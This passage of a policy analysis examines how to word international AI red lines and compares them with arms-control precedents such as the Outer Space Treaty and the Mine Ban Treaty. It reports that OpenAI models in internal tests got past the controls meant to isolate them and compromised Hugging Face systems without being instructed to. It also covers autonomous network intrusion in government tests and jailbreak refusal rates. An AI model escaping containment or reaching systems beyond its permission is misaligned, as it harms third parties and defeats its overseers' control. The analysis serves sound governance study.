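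It works less well for AI that helps to train its successor. The campaign's line also covers systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" without authorisation, and AI companies already use models to write code and evaluate other models. The prohibition should allow a model to fix a bug in the training software, but not to design and run the training of a more capable version without telling anybody. It is harder to apply to a company whose models do nearly all of the research while a manager approves each training run. The company has not crossed the line, because a human has explicitly authorised the improvement, even if the manager barely understands what the models are proposing. The company could also argue that the successor is a different system, so no system has improved itself.

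Authorisation is therefore a sensible test for evolutionary algorithms but a poor one for the case that many of the campaign's supporters fear most. Segerie suggested borrowing a criterion from OpenAI's safety framework, which is met when AI enables a company to make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to sustain that pace for several months. This is easier to measure, but it limits the speed of progress rather than prohibiting unauthorised progress, and companies could argue about what counts as a generation. Negotiators would probably do better to treat copying and improvement separately and agree on copying first.

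### Three readings of the line on cyberattacks

The campaign has made its red line on offensive cyber agents more specific since Habryka criticised it. In 2025 the line was a ban on "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The Global Call for AI Red Lines now adds that the ban covers, at minimum, mass attacks that let novices trick people out of their passwords, attacks on well-defended infrastructure carried out autonomously from start to finish, and the exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

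Even with the three additions, it is unclear whether the line forbids a capability, a release or a use. "Capable" describes what a system could do, "release" is something a developer does, and the additions are mostly attacks, which somebody has to carry out.

The choice now has practical consequences. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger security than the one the institute had used in April, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the limits of the test. The institute had switched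 off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended.

If the prohibition covers a *capability*, OpenAI may already have violated it by building these models, whatever safeguards it adds. The test does not fully establish this, because the simulated company did commercial research and was not critical infrastructure. A developer cannot test a model's abilities until it has at least partly trained it, so a cautious company would have to stop well short of the prohibited capability. The ban would deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Governments would also now be asking a company to withdraw a product, which is harder than asking it not to build one.

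If the line forbids an uncontrolled *release*, OpenAI has a good case that it complied. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors. The institute tested the models without those safeguards, so its results are not evidence of a breach. A developer that published the weights of an equally capable model would have a much weaker case, because users could remove the safeguards.

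But a ban on release would not cover what happens inside a company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

If the line forbids a *use*, the institute's tests did not breach it, because the institute attacked its own network. Most countries already outlaw hacking, so this reading would change little for ordinary criminals. A promise by governments not to use such agents themselves would be new, but the governments with the best hackers would be reluctant to make it. It is also unclear who the user was in the Hugging Face incident.

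Interpreting the prohibition as applying at release fits the campaign's words best and is probably the most practical option. It would need a separate rule on how companies must contain dangerous models during development.

### What OpenAI did at its own threshold

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds of the kind the companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the campaign presents these frameworks as early versions of red lines on AI behaviour. The campaign quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to apply this rule for the first time in August 2026.

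Under its framework, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if the model can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It is also "Critical" if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said the largest planned run was still on hold.

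The company restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. The company accepted delays and explained its decision publicly. But it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed, because OpenAI also attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident.

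OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets a company that reaches the threshold continue if it has sufficient safeguards during development and before release, so the threshold did not prohibit anything. A red line with no exceptions on the same capability would have kept Astra off the market however good the safeguards were.

OpenAI also judged its own compliance, and its leaders can reject its internal safety group's recommendations. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that the company said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached the top threshold. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI said it wanted to cover more of the training process, but a limit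 does little to constrain a company that can change it once its models reach it.

Company thresholds are more useful to negotiators as draft definitions, but even then they leave a lot to judgement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI had found that the model could break into a hardened browser and operating system, and the AI Security Institute later said that its own results supported the Critical rating. These evaluators ran different tests, so they could all be right. But if the same dispute arose under an international agreement, each government could cite whichever evaluator suited it.

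### The burden of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August because it could not rule out that Astra was over the threshold. If it had waited until it was convinced, it would have acted on 1 September. An agreement that requires developers to show that a model is safe would have required controls on 7 August. One that requires a regulator to show that the model is dangerous would have required them on 1 September, or later still because regulators have less access to the model.

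The campaign's supporters want the burden to fall on developers, and give three reasons why the developers of current models probably could not meet it. The models' inner workings are too opaque for anybody to predict their behaviour with high confidence. Developers also train them largely to imitate human writing, and humans do many of the things that red lines would forbid. A low average error rate is not enough either, because people deliberately search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

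Testing can establish little about rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000 such tests, the rate could be three in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day if people gave the model a million similar tasks daily. To show that the rate was below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, all resembling the model's real work.

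Deliberate attackers make this worse because they can keep trying, so even a high refusal rate is not close to "never". Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that can catch what the model does not refuse.

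OpenAI seems to agree that stronger evidence is out of reach for now. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* endorses the kind of structured safety arguments used in other dangerous industries, but calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is a problem for Segerie's analogy, which relied on those two industries.

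The word "never" therefore has a different meaning in each kind of prohibition. A government can keep a promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, because its own officials decide what to connect to the launch system. But a developer cannot honestly promise that a model will never help anybody with a biological weapon. An agreement that literally required this would force developers to withdraw today's large language models, or at least remove the relevant abilities. Some supporters of the campaign would accept that, arguing that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can currently achieve.

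Governments unwilling to go so far would have to treat "never" as a very low probability, as nuclear regulators do. The agreement would then have to state the probability and how to estimate it, which raises the problem of finding a scale again. The rule would change from "AI must never do this" to "developers must show that this is sufficiently unlikely". That is weaker as a slogan, but developers could at least try to satisfy it.

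### Signatures and visible breaches

Vague wording probably does gain signatures. Segerie was in a good position to know what the signatories would accept, and governments have more to lose from a specific commitment than a retired president does. But vague wording makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the agreement. If governments had promised in 2025 to prevent "dangerous" cyber agents, each could now call Astra safe or dangerous, whichever suited its interests. OpenAI had published its criteria and what it would do, so journalists and rivals could compare its conduct with its promise.

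Precise wording matters more in a political agreement than in a treaty, even though vague wording is also more tempting there. The main penalty for breaking a political agreement is the reaction of other states, and they can react only if they can tell that a breach has occurred.

Precise wording has other drawbacks besides fewer signatures. A developer can stop just short of a precise limit, and the limit can go out of date. The AI Security Institute spent five months building and securing its hardest test and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it on its first use. An agreement that named a particular test might be out of date before ministers signed it.

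Segerie proposes putting a short prohibition in the text and leaving the measurements to a technical body, which would update them as the science changes. This would help keep the agreement from going out of date, but governments would be signing without knowing exactly what they were accepting, and might end up fighting over the technical body's decisions instead. They could reduce this risk by attaching a list of cases they have already decided. For example, ministers can decide whether an agent may start 50 copies of itself on a user's account without having a complete theory of self-replication. If they cannot agree on a case like this, it is better to find out before they sign.

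## Earlier cases in which a political commitment came before a treaty, or instead of one

Governments have often made a non-binding promise before negotiating a treaty. Six such promises, on weapons, chemicals and nuclear accidents, led to treaties between 14 months and 13 years later. A seventh, on human cloning, did not lead to a treaty.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep nuclear weapons, and any other weapons of mass destruction, out of outer space. This resolution is the nearest precedent for what the organisers of the Global Call want. It was non-binding but contained a specific prohibition, both superpowers supported it, and the prohibition became part of a treaty a little over three years later.

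Earlier attempts to keep weapons out of space had failed. FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, describes several Western proposals between 1959 and 1962. The Soviet Union would agree only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union dropped this condition after the two countries signed a ban on most nuclear tests in August 1963. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Assembly that his government wanted to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the United States did not intend to put any there.

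In December the Assembly also adopted, without a vote, the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), which covered the exploration and use of space more generally. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* treats the two resolutions as the basis of the Outer Space Treaty. The United States pressed for that treaty in 1965 and 1966 to maintain progress on arms control. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the Assembly asked its space committee to consider a draft in December 1965. Both superpowers submitted drafts in June 1966. The American draft covered only the moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space. Negotiators settled the remaining issues by December, and the treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967.

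Neither superpower gave up much. A missile on the ground was cheaper and easier to control than a bomb in orbit, and the treaty does not restrict missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets. The United States had accepted the 1963 resolution without verification provisions because it believed its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

As far as anyone knows, no country has ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit, a record about as good as any in arms control. But tracking a satellite does not reveal what it carries. In November 2026, German media reported that Russia had assembled a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, and could launch it as early as December. Russia called the reports propaganda and said it strictly observed the treaty. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting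 anything nuclear in orbit (*What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, 2026).

As Cotterell (2026) points out in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, neither the treaty nor any other international instrument provides a procedure for checking compliance with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. The General Assembly reaffirmed it that December by 167 votes to four, with six abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. Three think tanks concluded in November 2026 that verification was feasible, for example through inspections before launch, but the parties have not arranged any verification in the nearly 60 years since the treaty was agreed.

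### The nuclear test moratorium

The test ban that changed the Soviet position had also begun with a non-binding commitment, though a much less successful one. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout, the radioactive debris from these explosions, alarmed people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviets announced that they were halting their tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

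In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), issued on 22 August, Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. Nobody signed an agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through more tests before the talks opened on 31 October. Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviets had kept testing for a few days after that, but he did not call off the American halt, as his condition allowed.

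The halt in testing lasted longer than the American and British promises to observe it. The two countries extended those promises to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did. Time magazine observed that the United States would have to either accept the propaganda loss of going first or let the suspension continue. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) said the United States considered itself free to resume and promised only to announce any tests in advance. None of the three countries tested for another 20 months, although France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

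Meanwhile the negotiators could not agree on verification. The Geneva scientists had based their estimate for underground tests largely on a single explosion. According to Starbird in *Record of Cabinet Meeting*, American tests in October 1958 suggested that the proposed network would detect less than they had thought. Burr and Montford note that this finding later proved wrong, but by then it had already damaged the talks. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, partly because it hoped to open up Soviet society. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The Americans originally wanted about 20 inspections a year. Kennedy eventually considered settling for six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

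The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in the next three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Bowdoin College's *echoes of the steppe* quotes Soviet statements that acknowledged the harm from fallout and justified the tests as necessary for defence. A series on this scale takes a long time to prepare, so the Soviets presumably began preparing while they were still observing the halt. The Americans resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

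The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into trying again. In June 1963 Kennedy called for better relations in a speech that Khrushchev praised, and a new round of talks then began in Moscow. This time the negotiators left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished in 12 days. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

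The treaty ended atmospheric testing by all three signatories. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Underground testing became routine, so the treaty did far more for public health than for disarmament.

The moratorium is a mixed precedent for the campaign. It gave people almost three years with very little new fallout, which was a benefit even apart from the treaty. It also kept the negotiations going, and the Americans first proposed an atmospheric ban during it, in 1959, although the Soviets refused. But the moratorium ended nearly two years before the treaty was signed, and the treaty covered only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

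### Landmines and cluster munitions

In the quickest cases, governments promised to negotiate a ban but did not promise to follow one in the meantime. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. In May 1996 its parties tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada invited the governments that wanted one to Ottawa that October.

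*Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada* (Moher, 1996) conveyed the resulting declaration to the UN on behalf of the 50 participating states. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* counts 48 that agreed to it. The states that agreed committed themselves to the "earliest possible conclusion" of a binding ban on anti-personnel mines, but promised only to work for "progressive reductions" in new deployments. Under an accompanying plan, Austria would draft a treaty, Canada would propose a verification framework, Belgium would host a conference in June 1997, and ministers would return to Canada to sign by December.

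They kept to this timetable. Negotiators in Oslo finished the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in two and a half weeks in September 1997, as the Acronym Institute recorded. That December, 14 months after the declaration, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

In 1996 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution urging states to negotiate a binding ban on landmines, and 155 states voted for it with none against. At the later talks in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. The Arms Control Association quotes Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, saying that the treaty had "no exceptions and no loopholes". The ban's supporters were willing to lose the United States rather than allow exceptions. Russia, China and India did not join either. Voting for a resolution, or even sponsoring it, is evidently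 a poor guide to whether a government will sign the treaty.

Most parties have stopped using mines and have destroyed their stockpiles, although the treaty's verification provisions are much weaker than those of most arms control treaties. Some non-parties, including the United States, also cut back for many years. Although the ban is absolute, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty once they thought they might need mines. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a summary by a mine clearance charity, reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025 but describes these withdrawals as a sign of difficulties ahead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production.

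The Mine Ban Treaty inspired a similar effort on cluster munitions, as MAG notes. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs do not explode until somebody touches them. After the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate for a ban in November 2006, Norway invited governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present promised to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

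That phrase is as vague as anything in the Global Call. But by May 2008 the negotiators had replaced it with a definition that exempted weapons only if they met strict technical conditions. For example, a weapon had to carry fewer than ten bombs, each weighing more than four kilograms and able to disable itself. Governments signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions that December, 21 months after the declaration. The result supports Segerie's view that negotiators can settle the wording later, at least when they have a deadline and the governments taking part all want a ban.

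The main military powers also stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. None of the three is a party to the convention, so they did not break it. Lithuania left it in March 2025. The Ottawa and Oslo declarations show how quickly willing governments can write a treaty. But these governments already wanted one, so the declarations may have mattered mainly by setting a date.

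### Chemical codes and accident guidelines

Voluntary procedures can also become law, sometimes very slowly. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a code of conduct on pesticides, and in 1987 the UN Environment Programme adopted guidelines on trade in dangerous chemicals. In 1989 both organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent, under which governments of importing countries decide whether to accept a listed chemical and exporters are supposed to respect their decision. Poorer countries wanted it because they were receiving products that richer countries had banned at home, and they often could not test them.

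Governments began to negotiate a treaty in 1996, after running the voluntary procedure for several years. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, nearly 13 years after the first code, and it entered into force only in 2004. But the drafters did not have to invent much, because they had a working procedure, national officials who already used it, and a list of 27 chemicals to carry over into the treaty.

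The Convention does not ban any chemical, and its rules on consent have mostly worked. Adding chemicals to its list is difficult because every party has to agree. A few governments, including Russia's, have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, although the Convention's scientific committee recommended it. The dispute suggests that the technical body Segerie proposes for AI red lines would need the power to decide, or at least a way to proceed despite one objection.

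A disaster can make the step from a voluntary commitment to a treaty much faster. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines under which a country should promptly inform its neighbours if an accident released radioactive material across its borders. The Soviet Union did not follow them when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The world found out two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Experts met in Vienna that summer and used the guidelines as a basis for a treaty. Governments signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion and 20 months after the guidelines were published.

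The guidelines therefore failed when they were needed, but they later proved very useful as a draft for the treaty. The treaty has had lapses too. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium spread over Europe and no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the probable source to a region of Russia with a nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility.

A political agreement on AI could similarly be ignored until an accident makes governments want it. It would still be useful then, because a text negotiated calmly in advance is probably better than one written in a panic. But it would help little if the accident were one of the irreversible ones the campaign most wants to prevent.

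### Human cloning

Treaty talks on human cloning failed and produced only a political text. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban reproductive cloning, which aims at the birth of a cloned child. Almost every government supported this ban. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research, and rejected a treaty limited to reproductive cloning. Governments that had legalised this research, such as the United Kingdom's, opposed the wider ban. In 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

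On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Supporters of a total ban could read this as condemning all cloning, while a government that considered embryo research compatible with human dignity could conclude that the prohibition didn't apply to it. The United Kingdom and China voted against the declaration anyway, and the United Kingdom continued to permit the research. No treaty has followed in more than 21 years.

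The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists this declaration among humanity's successes and credits it with establishing "a crucial global norm". No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed, and many countries prohibit reproductive cloning. But the declaration is unlikely to explain the norm, because several of those countries had banned reproductive cloning before 2005, and the 34 countries that opposed the declaration also accepted the norm.

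The cloning talks cast doubt on the claim that states can agree on what to forbid. All of them rejected reproductive cloning, but they still failed to ban it because some would not accept the narrow prohibition without a wider one. The same could happen with AI. Governments might all reject AI help with biological weapons, but some could refuse to sign a ban unless it also covered autonomous weapons. Because the campaign has chosen not to endorse particular red lines, governments could easily disagree in this way about which ones to include.

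### The campaign's own precedents

The treaties that the campaign cites most prominently, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention, prove that hostile governments can accept prohibitions, but the campaign's proposal requires more than that. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine have them. Governments also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Finke describes as an unprecedented level of international control. The non-proliferation treaty has also had failures. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

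But governments negotiated both of these as binding texts from the start. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961 calling on states to conclude an agreement, but this was more like an invitation to negotiate than a political agreement on the prohibition itself. The nearest equivalent for biological weapons was Richard Nixon's unilateral announcement in 1969 that the United States would give up its own.

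The same is largely true of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In January 1989, 149 states condemned chemical weapons in a declaration in Paris, but by then negotiators in Geneva had been working on the treaty for most of the decade. The Montreal Protocol followed a framework convention, a binding treaty that set general duties but no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, leaving detailed rules to later protocols. The Protocol itself is closer to negotiated regulation than to a red line. It initially required only a gradual halving of the main chemicals, and governments strengthened it into a phase-out after industry had developed substitutes.

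The Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, both rejected by the great powers, are better examples on the campaign's list of a political commitment leading to a treaty. Governments adopted the nuclear treaty in 2017, after 127 of them had endorsed a political pledge, started by Austria, to work for a ban. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The organisers present both treaties as proof that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can succeed without the largest military powers. Such coalitions can produce a treaty, but the nuclear ban has not eliminated any warheads.

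### The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is also the best argument against a prohibition that nobody can check. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and was one of the three governments responsible for administering it. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons in secret. The Soviet Union expanded its arsenal despite the ban, through a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

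The Convention had no inspectorate. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach but could not prove it. The truth emerged only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992.

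Former Soviet participants later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme, but had no way to convince them. A lack of verification therefore lets governments cheat and also keeps those that comply from reassuring others.

In 1995, governments began negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheaters while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Frontier AI developers would raise the same objection to inspections of their models.

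By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate, which has verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This does not rule out undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, gave up the stockpile it had declared, and then used sarin again in 2017. Still, inspectors could investigate the attack and publicly attribute it, which is far more than anyone managed after Sverdlovsk.

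The Biological Weapons Convention may have kept some governments from building these weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale even though it was legally binding. A political agreement on AI would offer less legal protection, so it would depend even more on verification.

### The seven cases compared

| Non-binding step | What governments undertook | Treaty and time until signature | Has it held? |
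|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | To stop nuclear tests during talks | Limited Test Ban Treaty: 5 years | Moratorium collapsed in 1961; the three original parties have kept the treaty's ban on atmospheric tests |
| Space resolution, 1963 | To keep weapons of mass destruction out of space | Outer Space Treaty: 3 years 3 months | Yes, as far as anybody knows |
| Accident guidelines, 1985 | To warn neighbours of radioactive releases | Early Notification Convention: 20 months | Soviet Union ignored the guidelines in 1986; treaty mostly kept |
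| Chemical trade codes, 1985 and 1987 | To inform importers and, from 1989, respect their refusals | Rotterdam Convention: nearly 13 years | Mostly, but a few parties block new listings |
| Ottawa Declaration, 1996 | To negotiate a ban on landmines | Mine Ban Treaty: 14 months | By most parties; five have decided to leave |
| Declaration on Human Cloning, 2005 | To prohibit cloning contrary to human dignity | None after 21 years | No confirmed cloned births; embryo research continued |
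| Oslo Declaration, 2007 | To negotiate a ban on cluster munitions | Convention on Cluster Munitions: 21 months | By most parties; Lithuania has left |

The Ottawa and Oslo declarations did not prohibit the weapons, so the speed with which treaties followed is weak evidence for the campaign. Only the test moratorium and the space resolution committed states to refrain from something dangerous before a treaty was agreed, and both took more than three years to become treaties. The moratorium broke down because both militaries badly wanted to test, while the space resolution held, since neither superpower wanted the weapon it covered.

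The table also can't be used to estimate how often political commitments lead to treaties. Six of the seven it lists were followed by treaties, but people remember declarations like Ottawa because of the treaty that followed, and nobody compiles lists of the forgotten ones. The General Assembly alone passes hundreds of resolutions a year. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments that could not agree on a forest treaty adopted non-binding forest principles instead, and they still have no forest treaty. In 1961 the Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons a crime, but a treaty banning them took another 56 years, and no nuclear-armed state is a party to it.

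Six of the seven cases succeeded, a rate of 86%, but counting six more failures like the cloning declaration would lower it to 46%. That is just below the break-even point in the earlier illustrative calculation, where a political agreement that gave a tenth of a treaty's protection was the better choice only if it had at least a 47% chance of leading to a treaty. There are surely more than six such failures, although many would be poor comparisons because nobody seriously wanted a treaty. The actual rate is therefore unknown, and any estimate would depend largely on which declarations were counted.

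However, some of the missing cases would help the campaign, because a search that works backwards from treaties also misses successes that never led to one. In 1991 the General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas, which were killing dolphins, seabirds and turtles. Fishing fleets largely gave them up, although no global treaty followed. The United States helped by threatening trade sanctions against countries that ignored the moratorium.

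The cases also suggest a trade-off between speed and participation. Governments wrote the two fastest weapons bans without the United States, Russia or China. Those bans still do some good, because a country that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer whatever the great powers do. A ban on self-replicating AI would do much less good without the United States and China. When the superpowers joined other bans, they either gave up weapons they did not want, as with weapons in orbit, or limited the ban to what they could monitor from a distance, as with nuclear tests.

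General-purpose AI also differs from the things earlier agreements prohibited. A landmine has one purpose, so a government that gives it up loses little outside warfare. Finke argues that AI combines the extinction risk of nuclear and biological weapons with the economic sacrifice of environmental rules. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments will accept such a sacrifice when substitutes are available, but a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute. Companies are also improving the technology much faster than states usually negotiate. The test ban came five years after Eisenhower's offer, but nuclear explosions had not become any harder to define in that time.

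Of these technologies, biological research probably resembles AI most closely. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Training a frontier AI model requires a large data centre, which is much harder to hide than a few fermenters. But finding the data centre does not reveal what the model can do, just as tracking a satellite does not reveal whether it carries a bomb.

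## Multilateral political commitments on AI since 2023

Before agreeing earlier weapons treaties, governments promised either to refrain from something dangerous, as with weapons in orbit, or to negotiate a ban by a set date, as in Ottawa and Oslo. Since 2023 they have adopted a series of political texts on advanced AI, some jointly with companies, but have promised very little of either kind. The organisers of the Global Call had planned a route through the international meetings on AI that would end in December 2026, and governments' progress is fairly easy to judge against that plan.

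### Bletchley and Seoul

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Both the United States and China signed, which was probably its main achievement. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They resolved to study these risks together and to develop national policies, which could differ. They did not prohibit anything or set a threshold.

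Governments followed up the Bletchley summit mostly by creating institutions. The United Kingdom and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models, and governments commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the report's 2026 edition recognised red lines as an emerging concept in governance. At that first summit, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, had also agreed that governments should help to test new models before release, which was more specific than what the larger group agreed in the Bletchley Declaration.

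The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to the idea of a red line. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, signed a statement listing capabilities that could pose severe risks. These included helping with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to copy and adapt itself without explicit human approval. The second is very close to the campaign's later line on self-replication, but the ministers described it as a risk without forbidding it. They also promised to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI did not contain any such proposals.

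Sixteen companies, and later 20, went further than the ministers by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government has accepted a comparable limit on frontier AI in any later summit text.

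A weakness of the promise is that each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore release Astra after concluding that the system had reached the highest threshold.

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their thresholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published safety policies in 2025. These included most of the leading American developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed both the Seoul commitments and the Global Call but was not on METR's list.

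This is a respectable result for a promise that carried no penalty. Publishing a policy is the easy part, however, and is weak evidence that a company would stop at its own threshold. The commitments have also had a modest legal effect. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks of this kind, including their thresholds. This turned a voluntary commitment into binding law, although only through a state legislature, and developers still set the thresholds themselves.

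### Delhi, Évian and Geneva

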